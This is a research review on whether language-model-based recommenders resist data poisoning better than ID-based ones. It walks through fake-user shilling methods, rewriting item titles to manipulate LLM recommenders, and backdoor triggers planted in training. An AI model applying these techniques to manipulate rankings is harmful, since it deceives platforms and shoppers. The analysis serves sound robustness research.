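# Are language-model recommenders more or less robust to poisoning than ID-based ones?

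## How recommenders learn from IDs and from text, and how they are poisoned

A recommender system is software that predicts which items a person is likely to want and ranks them first. Online shops, news sites and video platforms depend on these systems. A high ranking is worth money to an item's seller, so sellers and others try to manipulate it. One way is poisoning, in which an attacker plants false records in the data the system learns from, for instance by registering fake customers who all appear to love the same product.

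Until a few years ago, most recommenders identified each item only by an ID number and learned about it only from records of who had clicked on it, bought it or rated it. Many newer systems also pass the item's title and description through a language model, a neural network that has learned the patterns of language from large amounts of text. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists ByteDance's HLLM, Kuaishou's OneRec and Amazon's Rufus among the systems already in industrial use. Whether this change makes a recommender harder or easier to poison depends on how much recorded interactions can still shape what the model learns about an item, and how much the item's text can.

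### Learning from IDs

An ID-based recommender keeps a table with a vector for each item. The vector is a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, which are random at the start. Each user also has a vector, which older designs store in a second table. SASRec, a 2018 model that many studies use as their ID-based baseline, instead uses a neural network to compute the user's vector from the sequence of items the user has interacted with. An item's score for a user is typically the dot product of their two vectors, which is large when both are long and point the same way. The system recommends the items with the highest scores.

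Training consists of nudging these vectors. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Where to Go Next for Recommender Systems?*, who trained ID-based and text-based versions of the same models side by side, used a common procedure. For every recorded interaction between a user *u* and an item *i*, the program picks at random an item *j* that the user has not touched. It then adjusts the model to make this quantity smaller:

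−log σ(s(u,i)) − log(1 − σ(s(u,j)))

Here s is the score, and σ is a function that maps any score into the range from 0 to 1. When the score is a dot product, each step moves the vector of item *i* towards the user's vector and the vector of item *j* away from it. Item *i* moves by an amount proportional to 1 − σ(s(u,i)), so it moves most when the model had given the pair a low score. After millions of steps, items that attract the same people lie close together. A phone case ends up near the phone it fits, even though the model has no information about what either object is. This is the collaborative signal, and it is the only thing that shapes an item's row in an ID-based recommender.

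A new item has no interactions, so no training step has moved its vector towards any user's. Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on MIND, a collection of clicks from Microsoft's news platform with about 80,000 articles. For articles absent from the training data, the ID-based model ranked the article the reader clicked next in its top ten 0.0125% of the time, the same rate as picking ten of 80,000 articles at random. For articles with fewer than ten recorded interactions, the rate was 0.0036%, which is worse than chance, presumably because popular articles crowd out the rest. The text-based version scored 0.59% on new articles and 3.06% on those with few interactions.

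### Text in place of the row

Yuan and colleagues call that text-based version MoRec. It replaces the ID-based model's row lookup with a pretrained encoder such as BERT, a language model that turns the item's title into a vector. A small extra layer adjusts the vector's length, and the rest of the recommender is unchanged. Items no longer have numbers of their own, so two items with the same title get the same vector, and a new item gets a usable one on its first day.

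How much interactions matter depends on whether training can change the encoder. If the designers freeze it, each title's encoding stays fixed and the interactions adjust only the later layers, whereas training the encoder lets the interactions change the language model itself. MoRec's main version trains the encoder. On MIND, it put the right article in the top ten in 18.2% of cases, against 17.7% for the ID-based model. With a frozen encoder the figure fell to 13.9%, and extra trainable layers raised it only to 16.7%. So a language model's unmodified encoding of a headline lacks some information about readers' tastes that click data supply. The name MoRec alone doesn't identify which version an attack study used. For example, *ID-Free Not Risk-Free* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes ID-free recommenders, including MoRec, as models that start from the encodings and learn user and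 item representations on top of them.

*Towards Universal Sequence Representation Learning for Recommender Systems* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents UniSRec, which keeps BERT frozen and trains a small adaptor on its output. The adaptor applies eight learned linear transformations to each item's BERT vector and mixes the results, using weights that differ from item to item. A sequence network of the same type as SASRec's then turns the user's history into a vector. Hou and colleagues trained the model on 14 million interactions from five Amazon product categories. To use it on a new category, only the adaptor needs to be adjusted, and only lightly. They built one version that uses text alone and another that adds an ID vector to each item's text vector.

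ZESRec, the system in *Zero-Shot Recommender Systems* (2021), represents items by their descriptions. It trains on one platform and then, without retraining, makes recommendations on another that shares no users or items with the first. Because it doesn't train on data from the second platform, fake accounts there can't contaminate its training.

### Language models that do the recommending

In MoRec and UniSRec, the language model only encodes items, and an ordinary recommender uses those encodings to make recommendations. In other designs, the language model does the whole task. In *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked four of these and described what each takes as input.

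RecFormer's input is the list of titles in the user's history, without IDs. It is built on Longformer, a language model for long texts, with further training for recommendation, and it can rank an entire catalogue. TALLRec is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, Meta's language model. Its input is a yes-or-no question in plain English about whether a user who rated certain titles highly would enjoy another title, and the probability of "yes" is the score. SPRec takes a fine-tuned model of this general type and trains it further in rounds, using the model's own earlier recommendations as negative examples.

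P5 handles several recommendation tasks through differently worded prompts and combines a user ID with an item title. CoLLM uses much the same question as TALLRec but inserts two vectors among the words, one for the user and one for the item. These vectors encode what an ID-based model has learned about each.

Generative recommenders usually represent each item by a semantic ID, a short code derived from its content. A program encodes the content as a vector and picks the nearest entry from a fixed list of vectors. It subtracts that entry, picks the nearest match for the remainder from a second list, and repeats this a few times. The numbers of the chosen entries form the code, so two running shoes might get 12-7-41 and 12-7-3. The recommender predicts the next item by generating its code one number at a time, much as a language model generates a sentence. Content determines which items share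 parts of a code, and the model learns from interactions which codes tend to follow one another.

These designs form a rough scale, from pure collaborative signal to pure text:

| Source of the item's representation | Examples | What interactions on the platform can change |
|---|---|---|
| Its own ID vector | SASRec | That vector and the shared network |
| ID vector and text together | CoLLM, UniSRec with IDs | The ID vector and some shared weights |
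| A code derived from content | Generative recommenders with semantic IDs | What the model learns about each code part, which similar items share |
| Text, encoder trained on interactions | MoRec (main version), RecFormer, TALLRec, SPRec | The language model's weights, shared by all items |
| Text, encoder frozen | MoRec (frozen version), UniSRec without IDs | Only the layers behind the encoder |
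| Text, no training on the platform | ZESRec | Nothing |

The middle of the scale is less clear-cut than the ends. For example, a semantic ID may draw on interaction data as well as content, which moves it towards the top of the table. It is also unclear which point on the scale gives the best accuracy. On office products, Hou and colleagues found that adding IDs to UniSRec raised the share of correct next items that appeared in the top ten from 10.1% to 12.8%, while SASRec scored 10.6%. But when Yuan and colleagues added IDs to MoRec with its trained encoder, accuracy on MIND fell from 18.2% to at most 17.1%.

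### Fake users

The oldest way to poison a recommender is the fake-user attack, also known as shilling or injection. The attacker registers accounts and gives each one a profile of invented interactions. Every profile contains the target item, usually with the highest rating, and filler items that make the account look like a normal customer's. Well-chosen fillers also steer the target item towards real customers. *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023), a software library for testing attacks and defences, sorts the methods by how the attacker chooses the fillers.

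A random attack picks its filler items at random and needs almost no knowledge of the platform. A bandwagon attack picks popular items. Many real customers have bought the bestsellers, so a fake customer who has "bought" them too resembles many real ones, and the target item's vector moves towards theirs. A segment attack targets a narrower group of customers by choosing fillers from the target item's own category.

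AUSH and Leg-UP learn to generate fake profiles instead of following a fixed rule. Both use a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fake profiles and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, so the fakes become harder to detect. A further training objective rewards profiles that promote the target item. These methods need training data, and in the RecAD tests the attacker could see 20% of the training set.

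Attack methods differ greatly in strength, even against recommenders that use no text. On RecAD's data from Amazon's games category, random profiles got the target items into none of the top-50 lists, while AUSH got them into about 44%. Withstanding random profiles is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and a study's results depend heavily on which attack it used.

### Three moments of attack

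Attackers use fake users to add false interactions to the training data. If a recommender processes text, they have two more ways to attack it. The three methods differ in when attackers introduce the false information.

In their survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) formulate poisoning as two nested optimisations. The platform fits its model to the real data D plus the malicious data M, and the attacker chooses M so that the fitted model promotes the target item. M has to cause harm through what the model learns from it in training.

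Altered text in the training data fits this definition, as do fake users. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025) examines attacks that plant a trigger during training. The model then behaves normally until someone appends the trigger to an item's title, which changes its recommendations in the attacker's favour.

If a seller rewrites an item's title or description after the platform has trained its model on clean data, this changes the model's input but not its weights, so strictly speaking it is manipulation rather than poisoning. It has no equivalent in a purely ID-based recommender, where a new title doesn't change the item's vector or score.

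The literature does not always distinguish poisoning a model's training from changing text after training. The survey by Wang and colleagues defines poisoning as interference with training, yet its list of data poisoning methods includes the attack by Zhang and colleagues, who changed titles only after training. *ID-Free Not Risk-Free* describes poisoning ID-free recommenders through rewritten text, although its formula fits the model to clean data. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks* uses the term for small edits to item descriptions in a system where a language model retrieves items by their text. The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, however, treats data poisoning and textual attacks as separate threats.

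There are still good reasons to include text changes made after training in the comparison. The attacker wants the same result as in poisoning, and researchers measure it in the same way. Sellers often write their own product text, so they can carry out the attack without fake accounts. A comparison that left out these changes would credit text-based recommenders with any resistance they have to fake users but ignore their vulnerability to rewritten text. A platform that retrains regularly will also eventually train on the rewritten title, at which point the change becomes poisoning too.

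### Measuring an attack

The attack budget is the limit on the attacker's resources, usually given as the number of fake users divided by the number of real ones. Researchers often set it at 1%, which Wang, Yu and colleagues call a considerable expense. Wang and colleagues, in their work on ID-free recommenders, regard even 0.1% as impractically high. A budget of 0.1% means 20 fake accounts on a research dataset with 20,000 users, but 100,000 on a platform with 100 million.

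Exposure is the share of users whose top-K list contains the target item, where K is the length of the list. In attack studies, hit ratio at K is this share averaged over all target items. Hit ratio is also a standard measure of accuracy, as in the MIND results above. In that use, it measures how often the list contains the item the user actually chose next, so a high value is good for the platform.

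Suppose a shop has 10,000 customers and shows each one 50 items. An attacker with a budget of 1% can register 100 fake accounts. Before the attack, the target item appears in the lists of 28 real customers, an exposure of 0.0028. Afterwards it appears in 155 lists, an exposure of 0.0155. That is about 5.5 times as many, which a study could truthfully report as a gain of about 450%. Exposure has risen by 1.3 percentage points, and 9,845 customers still do not see the item.

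These proportions are close to a real result. Zhang and colleagues report that their strongest text attack on RecFormer, which used no fake accounts, raised the average exposure of sports products from 0.00282 to 0.01547. If every list has 50 places, average exposure across the catalogue must equal 50 divided by the number of items, whatever the model recommends, so a catalogue of about 18,000 items gives roughly 0.0028. The targeted products therefore started with about average exposure and ended with several times that, but each still appeared, on average, in under 2% of lists.

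The gain needs to be stated in both absolute and relative terms. On a platform with 100 million users, the same 1.3 percentage points would put the item in front of more than a million additional people. Relative gains become meaningless when the starting exposure is close to zero, as it is for many of the obscure items that attackers want to promote.

The language-model recommenders TALLRec, CoLLM and P5 do not produce full rankings in these experiments, so Zhang and colleagues report purchasing propensity, the average predicted probability that a user will want the target item. A rise in propensity is weaker evidence than a rise in exposure, because the target item's probability can go up without the item entering any more lists if competing items still score higher.

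## Why text should blunt fake interactions, and why it adds a second means of attack

A simple linear model gives a reason to expect that text protects an item from fake users. The model is only an illustration, because most real recommenders learn vectors for both users and items and pass them through neural networks. But linear methods work well in this field. *Embarrassingly Shallow Autoencoders for Sparse Data* (2019) presents a linear recommender that beat various deep models on most of the public datasets tested. In *Language Representations Can be What Recommenders Need* (2024), a model that used language-model encodings instead of IDs outperformed leading ID-based models on several datasets, and a linear map was enough to turn the encodings into good item vectors. *LLM-Enhanced Linear Autoencoders for Recommendation* (2025) combines the two ideas.

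### How far fake interactions move a prediction

Suppose a platform wants to predict how much one group of similar customers will like each item, on a scale from 0 to 1. It describes an item by a list of numbers x, the item's features, and predicts the score w·x, where w is a list of learned weights. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared errors on the recorded interactions plus a penalty, λ|w|², which keeps the weights small. These weights satisfy

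A w = c

Here A is the sum of x xᵀ over all recorded interactions, plus λ times the identity matrix, and c is the sum of each interaction's features multiplied by its recorded value.

An attacker now adds m identical fake interactions with the target item, each with the value b. Call the clean prediction for that item y and the prediction after the attack y\*. The fakes add m x xᵀ to A and m b x to c, so the new weights w\* satisfy

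(A + m x xᵀ) w\* = c + m b x

Since xᵀw\* is just y\*, the second term on the left equals m y\* x. Moving it to the right and multiplying everything by A⁻¹ gives

w\* = w + m (b − y\*) A⁻¹x

Taking the dot product of both sides with x turns this into an equation about predictions:

y\* = y + m h (b − y\*), where h = xᵀA⁻¹x

Solving for y\* gives the result:

y\* = y + [mh / (1 + mh)] (b − y)

Statisticians call h the leverage. It depends only on the clean data and the item's features, and it is large when few genuine observations affect the prediction for that item. The attacker needs m = 1/h fakes to move the prediction halfway to b.

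An ID is a one-hot feature, a list with one position per item that has a 1 in the item's own position and 0 everywhere else. This makes the matrix A diagonal. An item with k genuine interactions has the entry k + λ, so its leverage is 1/(k + λ). If λ = 1 and an item has five genuine interactions, twenty fakes give mh = 20/6 and move the prediction 77% of the way to the attacker's chosen value.

With text features, the target item's prediction also depends on interactions with other items that have similar descriptions. An item in a well-populated category might have a leverage of 0.001, so the same 20 fakes would move its prediction by about 2% of the distance. An ID-based item would need 999 genuine interactions of its own to be as hard to move.

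| Item (λ = 1) | Leverage h | Movement towards b after 20 fakes | Fakes needed to get halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, no genuine interactions | 1 | 95% | 1 |
| ID, 5 genuine interactions | 0.167 | 77% | 6 |
| ID, 999 genuine interactions | 0.001 | 2% | 1,000 |
| Text, common type of description | 0.001 | 2% | 1,000 |
| Text, unusual description | 0.2 | 80% | 5 |

The value of 0.001 is realistic for a dataset of ordinary size. *Fast Low-Rank Tensor Decomposition by Ridge Leverage Score Sampling* (2021) explains that the leverages of all observations add up to the model's effective dimension, which cannot exceed the number of features. *How Well Does Generative Recommendation Generalize?* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used an Amazon sports dataset with 296,337 interactions and 18,358 items. On that dataset, the average leverage would be at most 300/296,337, or about 0.001, for a text encoding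 of 300 numbers, and at most 18,358/296,337, or about 0.06, for one-hot IDs. These averages assume a single set of weights for all customers. If the platform fitted separate weights for each small group of customers, each set would be based on fewer observations and the leverages would be higher.

However, attackers can pick an unusual item. *Breaking the Clusters* (2025) found that text-based item vectors are more unevenly distributed than ID-based ones. If some items therefore have few close neighbors, they lose the protection, as the last row of the table shows. A seller could exploit this with an odd product, or by giving an ordinary product an odd description, because the model would have little relevant evidence to outweigh the fake interactions.

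For ID-based systems, the formula predicts that items with few interactions are the easiest to promote. The results in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) are consistent with this. With 1% fake users on FilmTrust, a film-rating dataset, the attack raised the hit ratio about 15-fold for randomly chosen targets and 827-fold for cold-start targets, which have few ratings. Part of that difference must come from the cold-start items' very low hit ratios before the attack.

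### Spillover to similar items

The interactions that protect a text-based item come from its neighbours, and the same connection carries fake data back to them. Let z be the features of another item. The equation for w\* gives the change in that item's prediction:

change for z = (g/h) × change for the target, where g = zᵀA⁻¹x

If h is 0.001 and g is 0.0009, an attack that raises the target's score by 0.10 also raises the other item's score by 0.09, although no fake customer interacted with that item. With one-hot IDs, A is diagonal and two different items share no position, so g is exactly zero.

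Spillover harms the platform because one campaign can distort a whole category. It also makes manipulation harder to trace, because a seller could promote a product through fake interactions with similar ones, leaving nothing suspicious in the product's own record. Spillover hinders an attacker who wants to beat close competitors, since in this example the target gains only 0.01 on its neighbour. But the target gains more on items with unrelated text, so it could still enter more top-K lists.

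Linking item vectors directly to text has a drawback even without an attack. *Learning Vector-Quantized Item Representation for Transferable Sequential Recommenders* (2022) warns that this can overemphasise textual similarity, so it puts a discrete code between the text encoding and the item representation.

The exact zero for IDs comes from the linear illustration. In a real ID-based recommender, items influence one another through the users and network weights they share. *IndirectAD* (2025) exploits this with a "trigger" item that links users' existing preferences to a less relevant target. With fakes amounting to 0.1% of the Amazon Books data, the attack brought the target into the top 20 for 1.14% of users of an ID-based model, while the closest comparable method achieved zero. So fake data spread through shared customers in both kinds of recommender, and also through similar wording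 in language-model recommenders.

### Changing the text itself

A seller who edits a description replaces the features x with new features x₂. The weights stay as they were, and the score changes by

w·(x₂ − x)

In a pure ID model, which has no text features, this is zero.

Neither m nor h appears in the expression, so honest data give no protection here, although they weaken the effect of fake interactions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers really prefer waterproof bags and the model has learned a weight of 0.4 for that feature. If a seller adds "waterproof" to the description of a bag whose score is 0.2, the score rises to 0.6. To get the same increase, fake interactions with value 1 would have to move the prediction halfway to 1, which takes 1,000 of them at a leverage of 0.001. For the ID-based item with five genuine interactions, six fake ones would be enough. Collecting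 more honest data wouldn't weaken the edit, because the data would only confirm that waterproof bags sell.

Language-model encodings rarely have a separate number for each word, so a real seller can't work out the best edit this way. But some wording does seem to make these models rank products higher in general. *Beyond Utility* (2024) describes a case in which language models kept ranking a product first because of its long title, which included claims such as natural ingredients and large capacity. This is one hand-picked example, and the title was an ordinary one, not written as an attack.

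### Fine-tuned encoders

The ridge calculation holds the text features fixed, which matches a frozen encoder. If the platform trains the encoder, interactions can move an item's features away from those of its neighbours. A language model with billions of weights has enough capacity to learn a separate response to a distinctive title. The title would then work much like an ID, and the item's leverage would rise.

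Some evidence for this comes from *On the Memorization Behavior of LLMs in Generative Recommendation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-4B, a language model, to predict the next item in purchase histories from three Amazon categories. For each test user, the study listed up to 50 items that had most often come directly after one of the user's items in the training data, then measured what share of the model's top five recommendations came from that list. The share was higher than for TIGER, a generative recommender that uses semantic IDs but no pretrained language model. Neither enlarging TIGER to a similar size nor regularising the language model closed the gap. In five of six settings, the language model's accuracy gains over TIGER were also larger for users whose next purchase was on the list.

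Fake histories consist of item-to-item steps, so a model that repeats the steps it has observed is a natural target for them. But Kim and colleagues did not test poisoning, and a model that repeats frequent steps may not repeat a handful of fake ones. Their prompts also contained an identifier next to each title, so the model may have memorised the identifiers instead of the titles. The tendency to repeat steps also depends on training. When they also taught the model to name items that are related in meaning or that often occur in the same histories, it relied less on memorised steps, and the share of correct next items in its top five rose by 21% on average.

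TIGER memorises less than an ID-based model on some datasets. Ding and colleagues compared it with SASRec on seven datasets and split the test cases into those where the step from the last item to the next had occurred in training and those that required generalisation. On the steps seen in training, TIGER's ranking accuracy was 35% to 44% below SASRec's on three datasets and close to it or better on the other four. On the cases that required generalisation, TIGER ranked items more accurately than SASRec on six of the seven datasets.

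Ding and colleagues' explanation resembles the leverage argument. SASRec learns the step from one particular item to another, whereas TIGER learns steps between parts of codes, which many items share, and this sharing dilutes what it learns about any single pair. They tested this by shortening the lists of available code numbers, so that more items shared them. Accuracy on generalisation rose by about 10% on average, and accuracy on seen steps fell by about 8%. With more sharing, a few fake records about one item should therefore have less influence on that item and more on similar items. Kim and colleagues did not include SASRec, so it is unclear whether a fine-tuned language model memorises more or less than an ID-based recommender.

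Ordinary tuning for accuracy may push text-based systems towards item-specific learning. *Keeping the Index Open* (2026) reports that raising a content-only model's learning rate towards the best value for established items steadily worsened its retrieval of new ones. *The Elephant in the Room* (2024) found that a language model tuned on user behaviour was most useful for supplying starting values for item vectors, which became ID vectors again because each was then trained further individually. In the ridge model, a better starting value changes the clean prediction y but leaves h at 1/(k + λ), although pretraining may have other effects in a neural network.

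### Models that keep an ID alongside the text

Many platforms use text and IDs together, and in the linear model combining them removes the protection entirely. Adding features never lowers an item's leverage if the penalty stays the same, because the model can still fit the item in every way it could before. A hybrid's leverage is therefore at least 1/(k + λ), the value for the ID alone. With five genuine interactions, 20 fakes still move the prediction at least 77% of the way, and the seller can edit the text as well. Designers can reduce the problem by penalising the ID weights more heavily. A penalty of 100 on those weights lowers the minimum to 16%.

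Real hybrids differ in how much they rely on each part. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing ID and Text Fusion via Alternative Training in Session-based Recommendation*, examined each part of a simple model that joins ID and text vectors and trains them together. Throughout training, the ID part's accuracy nearly matched the whole model's, while the text part remained undertrained. Models trained on IDs alone often did as well as the hybrid or better.

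In *Are Multimodal Embeddings Truly Beneficial for Recommendation?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) replaced the text and image vectors in 14 hybrid recommenders with noise or constants, during both training and use. Ranking accuracy barely changed for three models, including the popular baselines VBPR and BM3. Most of the others lost between 20% and more than 60% of their accuracy, and text accounted for most of the loss. A model that ignores its text should respond to fake users and text edits roughly as an ID-based model would. Attackers can target the other hybrids by editing text, and can still use fake users to attack them through their ID channel.

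### Attackers who choose their context

The ridge attacker repeats one observation to try to move a prediction for the whole group. A real attacker can aim at a narrower situation, such as customers who have just looked at a particular bestseller. Genuine data about that exact combination are scarcer, so fake data have more leverage there, even if their leverage is low on average. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found that random fake histories did almost nothing to a generative recommender, while the same number of fake histories that placed the target right after a chosen popular item worked well on users who had just interacted with that item.

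### What theory guarantees about systems that use only ratings

Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, proved limits on the damage that fake users can do to collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users liked. Their theorems concern algorithms that output a probability for each rating a user might give a product. They call such an algorithm linear if training it on two sets of users together yields a weighted average of the taste distributions it would learn from each set alone. The ridge model is linear in the ordinary sense but does not meet this definition.

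Suppose that a share r of the user profiles is fake and that a real user rates n products one after another. The first theorem compares the predictions with and without the fakes, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a linear algorithm,

average divergence over the n products ≤ (1/n) ln(1/(1 − r))

The corrupted model is a mixture in which the clean model has weight 1 − r. It therefore assigns any sequence of ratings at least 1 − r times the probability that the clean model does, so the total divergence can't exceed ln(1/(1 − r)), however long the sequence. Each rating that the fake data predict badly shifts weight back to the honest data.

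By a corollary, the root-mean-square change in predicted ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most √(ln(1/(1 − r))/(2n)). This is below 0.05 for 10% fake profiles (r = 0.1) and 22 rated products (n = 22). Under this attack, a system that predicts likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time would still be right at least 75% of the time.

The theorem holds even if attackers coordinate and know both the algorithm and every honest rating. It assumes more about the real user, whose ratings must follow the clean model's predictions. A second theorem extends the bound to algorithms that become linear only as the data grow. For these algorithms, the bound holds approximately and with high probability, provided that honest and fake profiles are independent samples from two fixed distributions. A third theorem identifies the qualifying algorithms as those that recover the true distribution of tastes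 from enough data, under certain conditions on the possible distributions.

Nearest-neighbour methods, which predict from the most similar profiles, have no such protection. Yan and Van Roy constructed a case in which half the profiles are fake, and each fake copies an honest user's ratings and adds false ratings for the products that user had not rated. The copies remain among the nearest neighbours however many products the real user rates, and the error stays at about 0.24. In a test on Netflix ratings of 500 films, with fakes making up 10%, 30% or 50% of the profiles, two algorithms of the kinds the theorems cover stayed below the bound, while the nearest-neighbour method had much larger distortions for users with long histories. All three methods used only ratings, so robustness depends on the algorithm as well as on whether the recommender reads text.

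These guarantees do not apply to the comparison between SASRec and MoRec. Neither network's training ensures that pooled data will produce a weighted average, and the theorems do not deal with item text. The theorems also bound the average distortion over products, and Yan and Van Roy state that there is no guarantee for any individual product. An attacker usually cares about a single product. With 1% fake profiles, the bound would allow all the distortion to fall on one product and change its predicted rating by about 0.07. Yan and Van Roy suspect that many films have nearly equal predicted ratings, in which case a shift of that size could move a product above many competitors.

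## Experiments with standard fake-user attacks on text-based recommenders

If an item's text ties it to similar items, fake interactions with that item should affect a text-based recommender less than an ID-based one. In August 2024, Zhang and colleagues published an experiment that seemed to confirm this. They compared adding fake users with editing item titles and concluded that traditional fake-user attacks "are not effective in LLM-based recommendation models", because these models rely mainly on text. Later surveys draw a similar contrast. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) treats injected interactions as a way to attack traditional recommenders and text as the promising way to attack language models. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues count text attacks among the most prominent threats to language-model recommenders.

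The evidence that fake users fail is weaker than this suggests. Their effects in the 2024 experiment were small on one model and erratic on two others. In a second experiment, fake users did promote their target items.

### The experiment behind the claim

Zhang and colleagues used Amazon reviews of sports, beauty and toy products. They kept only users and items with at least five interactions, which left 35,598 users and 18,357 items in sports, 22,363 users and 12,101 items in beauty, and 19,412 users and 11,924 items in toys. In each category they picked 10% of the items at random as targets. They generated fake users with the RecAD library, using the random, bandwagon, AUSH and Leg-UP methods, and gave AUSH and Leg-UP access to 20% of the training data.

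The study covers four language-model recommenders but reports fake-user results only for RecFormer, TALLRec and CoLLM. The researchers did not train the fourth, P5, on data with fake users because they used a version that its developers had already fine-tuned. The table gives exposure in top-50 lists for RecFormer and purchasing propensity for TALLRec and CoLLM.

| Model | Category | No attack | Random | Bandwagon | AUSH | Leg-UP |
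|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecFormer (exposure) | Sports | 0.00289 | 0.00295 | 0.00299 | 0.00283 | 0.00299 |
| | Beauty | 0.00449 | 0.00402 | 0.00421 | 0.00430 | 0.00416 |
| | Toys | 0.00422 | 0.00422 | 0.00434 | 0.00382 | 0.00423 |
| TALLRec (propensity) | Sports | 0.040 | 0.055 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.044 |
| | Beauty | 0.057 | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.066 |
| | Toys | 0.555 | 0.365 | 0.549 | 0.526 | 0.579 |
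| CoLLM (propensity) | Sports | 0.578 | 0.572 | 0.568 | 0.551 | 0.540 |
| | Beauty | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.237 | 0.247 | 0.192 |
| | Toys | 0.384 | 0.249 | 0.349 | 0.496 | 0.398 |

The attacks hardly changed how often RecFormer recommended the target items. In sports, the two best attacks raised exposure from 0.00289 to 0.00299, which puts the average target in the lists of about four more users out of 35,598. In beauty, all four attacks lowered exposure. By contrast, editing the targets' titles raised exposure in toys to 0.017.

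The changes from the fake users are so small that they could be noise. Elsewhere in the study, Zhang and colleagues report a different exposure, 0.00261, for the sports targets on the fine-tuned RecFormer without any attack. The two no-attack figures differ by 0.00028, nearly three times the largest gain from fake users in that category, presumably because they come from different training runs or samples. Such noise matters less for edited titles, because researchers can test a new title on a model they have already trained. Testing fake users requires a new training run, which can itself shift the results.

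A further test suggests that fake users do have a real effect, though a small one. In toys, the researchers increased the number of bandwagon accounts in steps:

| Fake users | Share of real users | Exposure | Ranking accuracy (NDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.00422 | 0.0367 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.00434 | 0.0351 |
| 200 | 1.0% | 0.00448 | 0.0351 |
| 500 | 2.6% | 0.00463 | 0.0347 |
| 1,000 | 5.2% | 0.00481 | 0.0340 |

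Exposure rose at every step, which would be unlikely if the fake accounts had no effect. With 1,000 fake accounts, it was 14% higher than without an attack, so the average target reached about 11 more of the 19,412 real users. Ranking accuracy fell by 7%, and Zhang and colleagues point out that such a drop could alert the platform.

RecFormer may well have some resistance to fake users, because the platform's interactions, real or fake, account for only part of its performance. Before any fine-tuning on these categories, its ranking accuracy was between 42% and 66% of what it reached afterwards. But the experiment can't show how strong that resistance is, because it spread its fake users over so many targets.

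### A budget shared by 1,192 targets

Ten per cent of the toy catalogue is about 1,192 items. The main comparison in toys presumably used 100 fake users per attack, because its bandwagon result is identical to the result for 100 fake users in the stepwise test. That would be less than one fake user for every ten targets.

How thin this budget was depends on how many targets each fake profile contained, which Zhang and colleagues do not state. The linear model from the previous section shows how much the answer matters. Items in the toys data have about 12 genuine interactions on average. With λ = 1, an ID-based item with 12 interactions has a leverage of 1/13. If the fakes are spread evenly, its predicted score moves towards the attacker's value as follows:

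| Targets in each fake profile | Fakes per target, 100 accounts | Movement, 100 accounts | Fakes per target, 1,000 accounts | Movement, 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.6% | 0.8 | 6% |
| 7 | 0.6 | 4% | 6 | 31% |
| All 1,192 | 100 | 88% | 1,000 | 99% |

These figures are for an item represented only by its ID, so text gives it no protection. If each profile contained one target, or even seven, 100 accounts would hardly have affected an ID-based recommender either, and we could learn nothing about the value of text from the weak result on RecFormer. If every profile contained all the targets, the same result would be strong evidence of resistance. But such profiles would be far longer than those of real customers in this dataset, who average between seven and eight interactions. A recommender that uses only the latest part of a user's history would also miss most of each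 profile.

The number of targets also distorts the comparison with edited titles. Each target received its own new title, but all the targets shared 100 fake users. An attacker promoting a single product would use every fake user on it, and the experiment did not test that case.

Having so many targets also limits what any attack can achieve on this measure. A top-50 list has only 50 places, so even if targets filled every list, the average exposure of 1,192 targets could not exceed 50/1,192, or 4.2%, whereas a single target could reach 100%.

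### TALLRec and CoLLM

The results on the other two models, TALLRec and CoLLM, look more like instability than resistance. The random attack raised TALLRec's propensity for the beauty targets from 0.057 to 0.085 but cut it for the toy targets from 0.555 to 0.365. AUSH reduced TALLRec's propensity for the beauty targets to almost zero but raised CoLLM's for the toy targets from 0.384 to 0.496. Across both models, propensity rose in 11 of the 24 cases and fell in 13.

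One likely reason is that purchasing propensity depends heavily on the model's general tendency to answer "yes". Even without an attack, TALLRec's average for the targets was 4% in sports and 55% in toys, although the researchers picked both sets of targets at random. Retraining may shift this tendency for all items alike. To rule that out, the researchers would need to report the change for items that were not attacked.

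Both models were also poor recommenders even before the attacks. Zhang and colleagues report their AUC, the probability that a model scores an item the user liked above one the user did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and the clean models scored between 0.56 and 0.59. AUC was lower after the attacks in all 24 cases, at worst 0.53. So the fake data probably influenced these models, but it made the recommendations worse without reliably helping the targets.

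CoLLM should have been the easiest of the three to poison, since it takes in ID vectors from a conventional recommender alongside the titles. Its results don't clearly support this, but they vary too much to rule it out.

### The same attacks without a language model

Some of these attacks also fail against recommenders that read no text. RecAD's built-in recommenders, which Wang and colleagues list as MF, LightGCN and NCF, are all ID-based. In the library's own tests, Wang and colleagues measured how often target items reached the top 50 on three datasets:

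| Dataset | No attack | Random | Bandwagon | AUSH | Leg-UP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M (films) | 2.97% | 2.28% | 2.67% | 4.34% | 2.83% |
| Yelp (local businesses) | 3.75% | 2.14% | 2.57% | 3.93% | 1.62% |
| Amazon games | 0.03% | 0.00% | 5.23% | 43.92% | 22.86% |

Three of the four attacks made the targets less visible than before on the film and local-business datasets. The games dataset, with 3,179 users, was the only one where most of the attacks succeeded. If the attacked recommender had been a language model, the failures on the other two datasets could easily have been mistaken for evidence that text protects it.

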